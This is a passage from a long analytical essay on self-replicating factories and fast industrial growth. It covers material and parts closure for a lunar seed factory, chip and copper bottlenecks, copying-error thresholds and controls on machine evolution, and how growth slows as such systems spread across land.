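Four kilograms of boron is plenty, because it can dope at least a tonne of chips. Hydrogen is the critical element, because the chemicals on the team's list use 95 per cent of the supply, leaving only 10 kilograms a year for leaks and other losses. If that were too little, the factory could process more soil, take longer than a year to copy itself or import hydrogen from Earth. Scientists have since found ice near the Moon's poles, which Metzger and colleagues expect to provide vast quantities of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen.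 A factory there would probably not run short of these elements, but one elsewhere would have to bring them in.

The team showed that its list of elements was plausible, but it didn't add up how much of each element every machine would contain, which it called beyond the scope of the study.

### Can the factory make every part?

To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and valve in the factory and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, estimates that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system. The team instead argued from typical machines. If an average part weighs 100 grams, a 100-tonne seed has about a million parts. The team assumed there would be about a thousand kinds of part, mostly familiar ones such as bolts, shafts, wires and pipes.

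The team then chose four processes that could make most of the parts: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour, drawing basalt into fibres, and cutting with lasers. One robot would prepare moulds for 100 parts at a time. To make a million parts in a year, it would have to complete 10,000 batches, spending 52 minutes on each, or about 30 seconds per part. The team thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern. About one part in ten would also need laser machining. The lasers would use carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, which the factory could get from the soil, and a laser might be accurate enough to shape the mirrors for the next laser.

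This is a reasonable argument for bolts and pipes, but it leaves out microelectronics. The appendix allows 7 tonnes for the equipment to make them, while the table in *Feasibility* allows 3. Both figures are far too low for a modern chip factory, where a single machine for printing the finest circuit patterns weighs more than 150 tonnes, more than the NASA team's entire seed.

### Could a system avoid microchips?

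Ellery considers it impractical to make solid-state electronics, such as microchips, from lunar resources. He proposes vacuum tubes instead, which switch currents by controlling a stream of electrons between metal electrodes. None of their materials has to be nearly as pure as electronic-grade silicon.

The drawback of vacuum-tube computers is their size. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed nearly 30 tonnes and performed about 5,000 additions per second. Binder's model uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) middle estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If that is right, matching one brain would take 200 billion ENIACs.

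Ellery hopes to reduce the bulk with analogue neural networks, circuits that process continuous voltages instead of digital numbers. Ellery's 2017 paper describes a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small rover around obstacles. Such circuits may be good enough to control simple machines, but running a factory without help is much harder. A lunar system could import its main computers or take instructions from Earth, though either would reduce its closure.

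Ellery also avoids other scarce materials. His motors use electromagnets with silicon-steel cores instead of rare-earth permanent magnets, and his wiring uses nickel and iron alloys instead of copper. Some of the metals would have to come from buried asteroid fragments, because ordinary lunar soil contains too little of them.

In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery hypothesizes that printed motors and tubes would be enough to build any machine. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper on the same project, reports that the printed motors were nearly finished but that nobody had yet printed a working tube.

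### Would chips hold up industry on Earth?

Industry on Earth already makes chips, but several things limit how fast it could make more. An advanced chip takes about three months and many hundreds of steps to produce. Besides pure silicon, a chip factory needs extremely pure water, gases and acids, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Building a new factory usually takes two to four years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on specialised suppliers.

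Factories that make even simple chips need a lot of equipment relative to their output. In Binder's design for a fast-growing solar supply, a factory that makes silicon power switches has a break-even time of 151 days, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell.

A commenter on the first article in Binder's series suspected that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck to doubling the world's machinery, and that doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. He didn't think this would prevent fast growth altogether, but he wanted to see an analysis. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, even with pessimistic cost estimates, and that an economy can make up for long construction times by building more factories at once.

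If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to open, the factories now operating were started when the economy was at most an eighth of its present size. Seven out of eight chip factories are therefore unfinished at any time, and chipmaking ties up about eight times as much equipment as it would without the delay. If it would otherwise take up 1 per cent of all equipment, it now takes up about 8 per cent, which is a large burden but does not stop growth.

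This works only once the economy is growing steadily. At the start, nobody has ordered the extra factories three years in advance, and spending more doesn't open them immediately. The commenter doubted that extra spending could make up for such long delays in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after about four doublings instead of at the first. He also thought that chips could soon limit the growth of AI.

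Binder's model of the transition did not lead him to expect a chip bottleneck. But he conceded he hadn't studied chips in detail and his model might miss the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. His reply is convincing about steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a delay of several years at the start. It also assumes that AI needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. Binder agreed that if AI cost a thousand times as much to run, computing could severely slow growth, though he expected costs to fall before long.

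The shortage might not affect older types of chips, which don't need ASML's most complex machines and are good enough for motors, sensors and power supplies. AI could run on them too, but less efficiently. In Binder's calculation, a server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces about 130 workers, which is roughly 90 watts per worker. If older chips needed ten times as much power, they would draw 0.9 kilowatts per worker, about as much as a small electric heater. Binder's economy still doubles in 18 months when robots and computers cost ten times as much, so older chips would probably slow growth but not stop it, as long as manufacturers could expand production quickly enough.

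### How much do poorer ores slow growth?

Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later, and some estimates add deposits nobody has found yet. Reserves can grow when prices rise or technology improves, so dividing them by yearly use doesn't show when a metal will run out. But as an economy uses up its best ores, each tonne of metal takes more digging, crushing and equipment.

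Copper is the most important example. Mines worked ore with about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and now work ore with about 0.5 per cent. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine has to process for each tonne of copper, but it hardly changes the cost of smelting, because mines concentrate the ore first. Binder estimates that the average copper content would fall to 0.25 per cent in an economy five times as large as today's, so mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent, and mining a tonne would take more than three times as much equipment as today.

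In rock with less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains. Extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier. Even in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of iron would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment.

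Binder concludes that poorer ores would lower his growth rate of 0.79 per year by about 0.02 and so lengthen the doubling time by about a week. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new equipment, and a fast-growing economy mainly needs steel.

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. After three doublings, the economy would be eight times as large and, with the same proportion of copper, would need another 5.6 billion tonnes. Binder estimates that 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. Copper would therefore last for about three doublings, after which the economy would have to use less of it relative to its size.

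Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Other substitutions have larger drawbacks. The strongest permanent magnets for motors that run hot contain dysprosium, a rare-earth element that miners can extract only together with 50 to 100 times its mass of other rare earths. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. One commenter calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Industry would use much less of both metals at such prices, but gold is hard to replace in some electronics.

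### Which elements would run out first?

The answer depends on what the economy builds. Binder calculated how much of each element his thin solar panels, batteries and power lines would need. At 6,000 terawatts the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 1,000 terawatts | Needed for 6,000 terawatts | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
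|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 0.22 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 16 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |

If growth started from 18 terawatts of solar power, about today's energy use, reserves of caesium and iodine would run out within two doublings, or about a month at one doubling every 16 days. Both elements are in the panels' light-absorbing layer. Seawater contains tens of billions of tonnes of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks engineers could design a panel without it.

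By Binder's figures, copper reserves would run out when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but this is true only if miners could also extract nearly all undiscovered copper and nothing else in the economy needed it. Nickel would run short even sooner. Nodules on the Pacific seabed contain more nickel than all the reserves on land, but no company had mined them commercially by 2025.

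Recycling does little to relieve these shortages while the system is growing. If equipment lasts ten years and the economy doubles every year, the machines now wearing out were built when the economy was about a thousandth of its present size, so scrapping them provides only about a thousandth of the material that new machines need. Once growth stops, recycling becomes essential. Binder designed his solar power system to last one year, so at 1,000 terawatts it would need another 884 million tonnes of copper every year without recycling. Even if recyclers recovered 95 per cent, replacing the rest would take 44 million tonnes a year, about twice what the world's mines now produce.

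## Do copying errors build up, and could they halt growth?

A machine system with plenty of energy and materials would still stop growing if its copies got steadily worse. Copying can damage the stored description of the machine, make parts slightly the wrong size, or produce a finished machine that doesn't work. Computers can already copy descriptions almost perfectly. Keeping parts accurate and machines working takes measurement, testing and repair, which use some of the system's output.

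### How long can a description be?

In the 1970s the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule such as RNA must copy itself for natural selection to preserve its sequence. Suppose that the sequence has L symbols and that each has a probability u of changing during copying. The chance of a perfect copy is then

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that the original makes s copies in the time a mutant makes one, that all mutants are equally slow, and that they never change back. The original keeps its place in the population only if it makes perfect copies faster than mutants copy themselves:

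s × e^(−uL) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the longest sequence that can persist:

L < ln(s) / u

For a given length, this also sets an error threshold, the copying error rate above which selection can't preserve the original design. If copying changes one symbol in 100 and the original copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants, the length L must be below 2.3/0.01 = 230 symbols. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a limit of about 100 for the same error rate, which corresponds to a smaller advantage for the original. It describes even that error rate as optimistic for the first replicating molecules.

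This simple model's main result holds under more realistic assumptions. If half of all changes are harmless, the longest possible sequence roughly doubles. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* finds that harmless changes raise the limit only modestly unless they make up nearly all changes. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* shows that a threshold can still exist when some mutants cannot reproduce.

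*Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that once the threshold is crossed, the mutants take over and the population then grows at their rate. Growth stops only if the mutants can't copy themselves.

*Viruses in astrobiology* gives the error rates in this table. The genome lengths are typical values, and the last column assumes that the original copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants.

| Replicator | Errors per symbol | Genome length | Errors per genome copied | Longest possible genome |
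|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA virus | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 10,000 | 0.01 to 1 | 23,000 to 2.3 million |
| Double-stranded DNA virus | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 50,000 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 23 to 230 million |
| *E. coli* | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion | 4.6 million | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 2.3 to 23 billion |

*Hypercycle* states that an organism's genome is roughly as long as the inverse of its error rate. This fits the least accurate RNA viruses, but the genome of *E. coli* is at least 200 times shorter than the rule implies. Bacteria make so few errors partly because they proofread. When the enzyme that copies their DNA adds a wrong symbol, it can back up, cut the symbol out and try again.

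Early life may have faced a vicious circle, because it needed a long genome to encode accurate copying machinery, and accurate copying to maintain a long genome. Engineers can avoid this problem by building error correction into the seed.

### Why can computers copy descriptions so accurately?

Suppose that a factory's description takes up a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. At one error per million bits, which *To evolve or not to evolve* gives as typical of spacecraft communications, each copy would contain a million errors. The simplest remedy is to store several copies and take a majority vote on every bit. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of about

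3u² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three errors in the whole description. With five copies the probability is about 10u³, or 10⁻¹⁷, which means one error in every 100,000 descriptions. Even if mutants copied themselves only 1 per cent more slowly than the original, Eigen's formula would then allow a description 1,000 times as long.

These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. Error-correcting codes need much less storage than full copies. A standard spacecraft code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block.

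The factory can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the description. If the new copy has a different checksum, the factory discards it and copies again. The chance that random damage leaves a 256-bit checksum unchanged is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Copying errors then delay the factory slightly but almost never reach the next generation. A checksum doesn't protect against mistakes in the original design, which the system would copy into every machine.

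### Can a machine make parts more accurate than its own?

A machine can have faults even if its description is perfect. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warned that a badly built robot arm might build more arms with the same fault. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) therefore treats physical errors separately from errors in information, and proposes measurement, feedback and testing as remedies.

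Suppose that each generation of machines adds an error a to the dimensions of its parts and passes on a fraction b of its own error:

next error = a + b × present error

If b is 1, the errors simply add up. A consistent error of 10 micrometres per generation becomes 200 micrometres after 20 generations, far too much for a ball bearing to fit its housing. If b is 0.5, the error never exceeds

a / (1 − b) = 20 micrometres

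however many generations follow. Machines therefore don't have to be perfect, but each generation must correct part of the error it inherits.

Toolmakers have long known how to do this. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth published a method in 1840 for making flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. A worker puts dye on one plate, presses it against another to mark the high spots, and scrapes them down. Two plates can fit perfectly without being flat if one bulges where the other is hollow, so the method uses three. If a, b and c are the heights of the bulges at matching points, the plates fit in every pairing only if

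a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The only solution is for all three to be zero. The worker also turns the plates against each other to remove any twist. Toolmakers can use flat plates to make straight edges, and use those to make the accurate slides that guide machine tools.

Lengths need an outside standard, such as the light of a common helium-neon laser. Its wavelength is 633 nanometres, accurate to about one part in a million even in a simple laser. A factory that measures its parts with this light doesn't inherit errors from its parent's rulers. It can measure a part, cut away the excess and measure again, so the final accuracy depends more on the measurement than on the cutting tool. It must also control temperature, because a metre of steel lengthens by about 12 micrometres for every degree it warms.

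RepRap printers are weak evidence that a closed system could keep copying errors from building up, because much of their accuracy comes from outside. The printed brackets hold steel rods and motors that the owner buys, so a slightly misshapen bracket doesn't make the rods less straight. Owners can also measure a test print and correct the printer's settings. A fully closed system would have to make its own straight rods and measuring instruments.

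### What if every generation is a little worse?

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, explores what would happen if machines failed to correct such errors. He suggests that this could explain why we see no self-replicating alien probes in the solar system. In his toy model, each generation works 5 per cent less well than the one before, so after n generations its quality is

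S = 0.95ⁿ

The time to make a copy is proportional to 1/(S − 0.1), where S is quality. Copying therefore slows as quality falls, and stops after 45 generations, when quality reaches 10 per cent.

A factory on Earth would run out of room long before then. A 100-tonne seed that doubled 45 times would weigh 3,500 trillion tonnes, thousands of times as much as everything people have built. The slowdown would matter sooner. If the first generation took a year to build, the tenth would take 1.7 years and the twentieth 3.3, so all 20 generations would take 38 years instead of 20 years.

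A growing population would degrade less than this single line, because the older and better machines keep making copies too. If every machine makes one copy per round, the average machine after 20 rounds is only ten generations from the seed. The owner could also use the oldest machines to make all the precision parts.

The 5 per cent loss is only an illustration. If each generation lost 20 per cent, copying would stop after about ten generations. Kowald accepts that engineers could build machines accurate enough for their errors to settle at a stable level, as those of ribosomes normally do, but he argues that engineers wouldn't want to. Accuracy takes extra equipment and time, and he thinks mortal designers would prefer probes that copied themselves quickly, even if the line eventually died out.

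A country racing its rivals might make the same choice, since it would need only a limited number of doublings. But Kowald's graph of copying time against accuracy is a sketch without numbers, and the fastest design may not be one whose errors build up, because poor accuracy also wastes time on copies that don't work.

### How much do failed copies slow growth?

Suppose that every machine makes one copy per cycle and that a fraction y of the copies work. The population then grows by a factor of 1 + y per cycle, so the doubling time in cycles is

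ln 2 / ln(1 + y)

| Share of copies that work | Growth factor per cycle | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 2 | 1 cycle |
| 90 per cent | 1.9 | 1.1 cycles |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 | 1.7 cycles |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 7.3 cycles |
| 1 per cent | 1.01 | 70 cycles |

As long as the existing machines keep working, failed copies slow growth but don't stop it. Even if half the copies fail, the doubling time rises by only 70 per cent.

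A complicated machine could easily do much worse than half. NASA's lunar seed would have about a million parts. If one part in 100,000 were defective and any defect ruined the copy, only one copy in 22,000 would work. If tests before assembly caught 99 per cent of the defective parts, about 90 per cent of copies would work, and the factory would have to remake only one part in 100,000. In this case more quality control would make growth far faster.

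Wear reduces growth in a different way, by removing machines that used to work. The metallurgist Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, stresses that replication must outrun degradation, and that repair equipment ages too. Suppose that a system would grow at a rate of 1 per year without wear. If its machines lasted only a year on average, wear would cancel all growth. If the system could extend their lives to ten years by spending a tenth of its output on repairs, it would grow at

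1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 per year

and double in about ten months.

Marinko is mainly concerned with interstellar probes, which would have to survive journeys of tens of thousands of years. We have almost no experience of machines that last more than about 50 years. Aging is a much smaller problem for a factory that doubles every year, because its average machine is less than a year and a half old. Faults that appear soon after a machine starts work are a bigger concern for such a factory.

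### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann showed in 1956 that a computer can be more reliable than its components. His method also relied on majority votes, but he allowed for the possibility that the voting components themselves fail. Suppose that a component takes a vote on three inputs, each of which is wrong with probability p, and that the component itself gives the wrong result with probability ε. If the failures are independent, its output is wrong with probability

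p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If ε is 1 per cent, the error rate with voting settles at about 1.03 per cent, even after thousands of steps. Without voting, a signal that passed through 1,000 such components would be no more reliable than a coin toss. If ε is above one sixth, errors build up even with voting.

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle to keep the failures independent, and his examples needed thousands of wires per bundle for high reliability. Such redundancy slows a self-replicating system's growth because the system has to copy the spare components too. Tripling the whole machine would roughly triple its copying time, whereas tripling only the electronics, if they make up 2 per cent of the machine's mass, adds just 4 per cent to that mass.

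### Could defective machines outgrow the original?

Eigen's formula assumes that the original copies itself fastest. If a mutant copies itself faster, s is less than 1 and ln(s) is negative, so no sequence is short enough to be safe.

In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues reported an experiment that showed this happening. They put RNA from a virus into a test tube with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After a short time they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Shorter RNA had an advantage because it takes less time to copy. By the end, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It replicated much faster but could no longer infect bacteria. It could lose its genes and still be copied because the experimenters supplied the enzyme.

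Something similar happened in Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs. An ancestor with 80 instructions gave rise to parasites with only 45, which had lost their copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, argues that Tierra's programs reproduce genetically, as von Neumann's machine does, rather than by inspecting themselves.

A factory could likewise grow faster if it stopped making products for its owner. Suppose the original design spends a fifth of its output on such products, and one machine in a million is a variant that spends everything on growth. The variant grows 25 per cent faster. After the original population has doubled 20 times, the variant would still make up only about 32 machines in a million, and it would need about 80 doublings to catch up. A short period of growth therefore gives a variant little time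 to spread, unless it has a huge advantage or appears among the first few machines. The danger lasts much longer than the growth, however, because the machines still compete while they are replacing worn-out ones.

### Can engineers prevent machines from evolving?

Evolution needs replicators that multiply, pass on their traits and sometimes vary. A self-replicating machine does the first two by design, and it will sometimes vary because no copying process is perfect. *To evolve or not to evolve* argues that some divergence is inevitable in a growing population and suggests that error correction might only slow evolution. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann intended his design to allow evolution because he wanted to know how machines could become more complex over time.

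Freitas and Merkle think that engineers can avoid this by preventing the variation. If a description has the wrong checksum, a machine could reject it or even destroy itself. Machines should also be unable to exchange instructions the way bacteria exchange DNA. They cite Drexler's view that building a molecular replicator that could evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

Part of the case is that mechanical designs are brittle. Living things evolved through small changes that each left a working organism, so they can still survive many small changes. Engineers make large jumps from one design to another, and a random change to a precise mechanism usually breaks it. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes this argument but also asks whether a defective lever could cause the same defect in every lever it helps to make. A checksum would not detect such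 a fault, so the factory would have to inspect the levers too.

Brittleness also protects a factory less than it protects a single small machine, because a factory with spare machines and flexible scheduling can keep working when one machine changes. This helps growth but lets more variants survive.

Engineers could limit the number of generations. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases his version on telomeres, the caps on our chromosomes that shorten whenever a cell divides. Each machine's memory would have a tail of blank cells, and the machine would physically remove one before copying itself. If each machine made two offspring in each of 13 generations, the population would stop growing at about 1.6 million. But allowing two offspring requires a second counter, and if that failed, the machine might copy itself without limit, much like a cancer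 cell.

Ellery also proposes storing the description in read-only memory, where a wire passes through a magnetic ring to store a 1 and around it to store a 0. This memory resists radiation and accidental changes, but at the density he gives, a billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres.

The most thorough way to prevent mutations in a machine's stored description is to build machines that don't store one. In the broadcast designs that Freitas and Merkle describe, machines follow instructions from outside and store none that they could pass on. Their owner can stop them all by switching off the transmitter. The machines could still pass on physical defects, so the owner would have to inspect them. A broadcast system also has a single point of failure, because one wrong instruction could spoil every copy under construction and losing the signal would stop all growth at once.

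## When does growth slow because the system is spreading through space?

Even a system that copies itself perfectly slows down as it spreads, because the machines in the middle run out of free ground and only those near the edge can still expand. This is called frontier-limited growth, and it is slower than exponential. How soon it begins depends mainly on how far the system can send its copies.

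### Factories that enclose one another

Suppose identical factories stand side by side on a plain, never move, and get all their materials from the ground they occupy. If their footprints are regular polygons that leave no gaps, they must be triangles, squares or hexagons. In each generation, every factory builds one copy against one of its free sides. Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by Taneja and Walsh, who found that doubling stops after three generations for triangles, four for squares and five for hexagons. A hexagonal factory never builds on its sixth side, because a neighbour's copy already occupies that space.

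After that, only the factories on the boundary can copy themselves. The length of the boundary grows as the square root of the area, so the number of factories grows as the square of time. For one arrangement of squares, the number after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8.

| Generation | Factories with unlimited doubling | Square factories on a plain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
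| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

### The changeover radius

Real factories can send machines further than the next plot, so they can keep doubling for longer. Suppose that a system covers a disc of radius R and that its area πR² grows at the rate λ. Then

2πR × dR/dt = λπR²

dR/dt = λR/2

For a disc-shaped system to keep doubling at a fixed rate, its edge has to move faster as the disc gets larger. NASA's lunar seed would cover a disc 60 metres in radius. If it doubled in area every year, its edge would have to advance at about 21 metres a year at first. After 20 doublings, the radius would be 61 kilometres and the edge would have to advance at 21 kilometres a year.

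If the edge can't move faster than some speed v, exponential growth ends when λR/2 reaches v, at a radius of

R = 2v/λ

With yearly doubling and an edge that advances 100 kilometres a year, the changeover comes at

2 × 100 / 0.693 ≈ 290 kilometres

when the system covers about as much land as New Zealand. The next doubling in area takes 1.2 years, the one after that 1.7 and the third 2.4, with each taking 41 per cent longer than the last.

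The formula agrees well with the result for hexagons. If the edge advances by one factory width per doubling time, the changeover radius is 2.9 widths. A disc of that radius holds about 30 hexagons, close to the 32 that five doublings produce.

A system that copies itself faster reaches the changeover at a smaller size:

| Doubling time | Changeover radius at 100 km a year | Area covered by then |
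|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 290 km | 260,000 km² |
| 1 month | 24 km | 1,800 km² |
| 16 days | 13 km | 500 km² |
| 1 day | 0.8 km | 2 km² |

A system that could double every day covers new ground no faster than one that could double every month once its edge is moving at full speed. To benefit from faster copying, its owner also has to speed up transport and construction at the edge.

### The Fisher wave

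The speed of 100 kilometres a year is only an assumption, though some living things spread that fast. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, spread north through Californian fruit flies at roughly this speed, probably with help from human transport, according to *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans*.

In 1937 the biologist Ronald Fisher worked out how fast a population spreads if its members multiply and wander at random. El-Hachem, McCue and Simpson (2021), in *Non-vanishing sharp-fronted travelling wave solutions of the Fisher-Kolmogorov model*, give the speed as

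c = 2√(λD)

where c is the speed of the front, λ is the growth rate where there is still plenty of room, and D is the diffusivity, which measures how quickly individuals spread out. On a plane, D is a quarter of the average squared distance that an individual moves per unit of time. For a factory that stays put, the relevant distance is from the parent to the site of its offspring.

If a system doubles every year, a front speed of 100 kilometres a year requires a D of about 3,600 square kilometres a year, which means that a typical machine moves about 120 kilometres a year in a random direction. For a given D, the front speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so a system that grows four times as fast spreads only twice as fast.

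Experiments support the formula for simple organisms. *Emerging predictable features of replicated biological invasion fronts* (2014) reports that measurements of how single-celled *Tetrahymena* move and reproduce were enough to predict how fast a population would advance along a narrow track. In *Range expansions transition from pulled to pushed waves* (2016), Korolev, Gandhi and colleagues found that the formula agreed closely with experiments on microbes that grew independently of one another. When the microbes needed one another to grow, the sparse population at the front no longer determined its speed, and the dense population behind pushed the front forward.

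Industrial machines resemble the cooperative microbes. A lone lathe at the frontier can't reproduce, because it needs a foundry, a power supply and many other machines nearby. Fisher's formula therefore suits small, self-sufficient replicators better than factories, whose front would advance only as fast as the industry behind it could supply new sites.

### Growth at the rim of a colony

Bacterial colonies show this changeover. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal establishment of dense bacterial colonies growing on hard agar*, placed single *E. coli* cells on a nutrient gel and watched them under a microscope. Each colony was a single layer of cells for 13 hours. At a radius of about 75 micrometres it buckled and began to pile up, after which its rim advanced at a steady speed (v) of 45 micrometres an hour. The cells could grow at a rate (λ) of roughly 1 per hour, so the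 formula 2v/λ gives a changeover radius of 90 micrometres, close to the radius at which the colony buckled.

Crowding seems to be why the rim of a bacterial colony advances steadily, although biologists long assumed the cause was cells further in running out of food. In *Spatiotemporal development of expanding bacterial colonies driven by emergent mechanical constraints* (2025), Kannan, Sun and colleagues tripled the sugar in the gel, and the rim advanced at about the same speed for 50 hours. Cells in the interior are so crowded that they stand upright, so their growth pushes the colony upwards instead of outwards. Only a band of flat-lying cells at the rim, about 60 micrometres wide in the simulations, pushes it outwards. Sugar and oxygen run short in the interior later, as the colony ages. Growth there then slows, and many of the cells die while the rim is still advancing.

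The same reasoning applies to factories. If only factories within a distance w of the edge can supply new sites, the edge advances at about

v = λw

and exponential growth ends at a radius of about 2w. A system that can ship machinery only 10 kilometres leaves exponential growth at a radius of about 20 kilometres, and one that can ship it 500 kilometres at about 1,000. Factories in the interior could still make products or build upwards, as the colony does, but stacking machinery makes it harder to shed heat.

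### Can seeds sent ahead restore exponential growth?

Roads, railways and ships let interior factories supply distant sites and let the owner found new centres far beyond the edge. Freitas and Merkle note that starting from many well-separated sites postpones the end of exponential growth, because each centre has room to double before it meets its neighbours. In the NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath describe how replicators at distant sites might join miners, surveyors and fabricators to form "satellite machine communities".

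If offspring travel at random, occasional long journeys speed up growth but don't fully restore it. Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, modelled a favourable mutation that spreads through a population by jumps of different lengths. On a plane, they let the chance of a jump to a particular spot at distance r fall as 1/r^(2+μ), so that a smaller μ means more long jumps:

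| Value of μ | How the mutation spreads |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | The radius grows at a constant speed |
| 2.5 | The radius grows as the square of time, and the area as the fourth power |
| Between 0 and 2 | Faster than any power of time, but slower than exponential |
| Close to 0 | Almost exponentially |

A distant place stays empty until a whole individual lands there, which may take a long time. Earlier, simpler calculations left out this delay because they treated the population as continuous, so a tiny fraction of an individual arrived everywhere at once and started to multiply. They therefore predicted exponential growth for all jumps of this kind.

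An owner can choose where to send seeds instead of waiting for chance to spread them. If each centre can double every year until it reaches a radius of 290 kilometres, about 570 centres could cover all the land on Earth while still growing exponentially. At 100 tonnes each, their seeds would weigh 57,000 tonnes, which would fit on one large cargo ship. A system that doubled every 16 days would need about 300,000 centres, because each could cover only 500 square kilometres before its growth stopped being exponential. Those seeds would weigh 30 million tonnes, about as much as the world's ships carry in a day.

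Each shipment has to be a complete seed. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) explains that if a species needs a minimum number of neighbours to grow, individuals that travel too far ahead die out, which is why long journeys don't speed up its spread. A shipment of half the machines a factory needs would fail for the same reason, unless more shipments followed. A company or country could also send seeds only where other governments allowed it or couldn't stop it, because most of the world's land belongs to someone else.

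Machines that move can avoid enclosure but not crowding. In 1956 Edward Moore imagined a self-copying barge that would gather minerals from the sea and multiply into millions. Freitas and Gilbreath report the physicist Freeman Dyson's objection that so many barges would often collide and that wrecks would build up on the seabed and along the coast.

### What distance costs

Transporting finished machinery takes little energy compared with making it. A lorry uses very roughly 1.5 megajoules to carry a tonne one kilometre, and a large cargo ship about 0.1. If a tonne of machinery takes 50,000 megajoules to make, carrying it 1,000 kilometres by lorry adds 3 per cent to that energy, and carrying it 10,000 kilometres by ship adds 2 per cent.

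Hauling raw materials takes far more energy than hauling the machinery made from them. NASA's lunar factory would process 40 tonnes of soil for each tonne of machinery. At the same 1.5 megajoules per tonne-kilometre, hauling that soil 1,000 kilometres would take 60,000 megajoules, more than making the machinery. Copper mines concentrate their ore on site for the same reason. A growing system would therefore do its heavy processing near its mines and ship mainly metal, parts and complete machines. It would also benefit from generating electricity near where it is used. In Binder's solar design, 3,000 kilometres of transmission lengthens the energy payback time from about four days to four weeks.

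Some plants are too large to put in every settlement. If one steel mill supplies a whole disc, the average distance from the mill to its customers is two-thirds of the radius, or about 190 kilometres at the changeover radius for yearly doubling. Each time the area quadruples, this distance doubles, and the system needs more lorries and roads for every tonne it delivers. At some point, building a second mill takes fewer resources than the extra transport.

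Time in transit matters more than energy if the system doubles quickly. Suppose all new machinery spends a month travelling before it starts work. By the equation for construction lags, a doubling time of one year rises to only 12.7 months, but one of 16 days rises to 31 days. Founding a new centre causes much less delay, because the seed makes the journey once and later copies can start work near where they were built. Binder's allowance of up to 12 days per transport link covers the regular deliveries still needed between mines, factories and solar fields.

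Building the infrastructure may be harder than moving the goods. At a radius of 290 kilometres, an edge that advances 100 kilometres a year adds about 180,000 square kilometres of land each year, roughly the area of Cambodia. Machines would have to survey and clear all of it, then build roads and power lines. Sending seeds ahead spreads this work over many places but doesn't reduce the work per square kilometre.

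### When would the land run out?

A planet's surface is finite, so the area a solar-powered system can cover with panels ultimately limits its growth.

The world now has roughly 3 terawatts of rated solar capacity. At about 200 watts per square metre of panel, that is 15,000 square kilometres of panels, half the area of Belgium. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so covering all of it would take

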